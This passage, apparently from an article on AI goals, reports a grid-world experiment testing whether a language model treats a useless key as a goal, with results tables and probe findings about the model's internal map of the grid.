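They then added a key. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, so the model needed the key to reach the goal. Other grids had no door, so the key was useless.

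| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

In the grids with a door, the model's behaviour was consistent with collecting the key either as a step towards the goal square or as a goal in its own right. Removing the door made the key useless, which separated the two possibilities. The model left the key alone in most attempts, so its main goal was to reach the goal square. But 75% of its bad moves in the grids without a door were towards the key. When two paths were equally short, it picked up the key more often than the 50% we would expect if neither the key nor anything else favoured one path.

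The key therefore influenced the model's behaviour without being part of the goal in the prompt. It is less clear whether getting the key was a second goal. The model may have had a weak tendency to approach keys because keys are usually useful in the stories and games it learned from. Before calling this a goal, we would want to know whether the model compensated for disturbances, for instance by finding another route to the useless key when a wall blocked the first.

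Arghal and colleagues also trained separate programs, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in writing about its next move, its internal activity contained less information about the general layout and more about the move.

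This is the kind of evidence Adams's theory requires, since the network apparently contains a state that stands for the location of the goal. But a probe can show only that the information is there, not that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues mention earlier work on a network trained to predict Othello moves, whose internal representation of the board causally affected its predictions. An experimenter could test the grid model in the same way, by altering the part of its internal map that marks the goal and seeing whether the model moves toward the wrong square.
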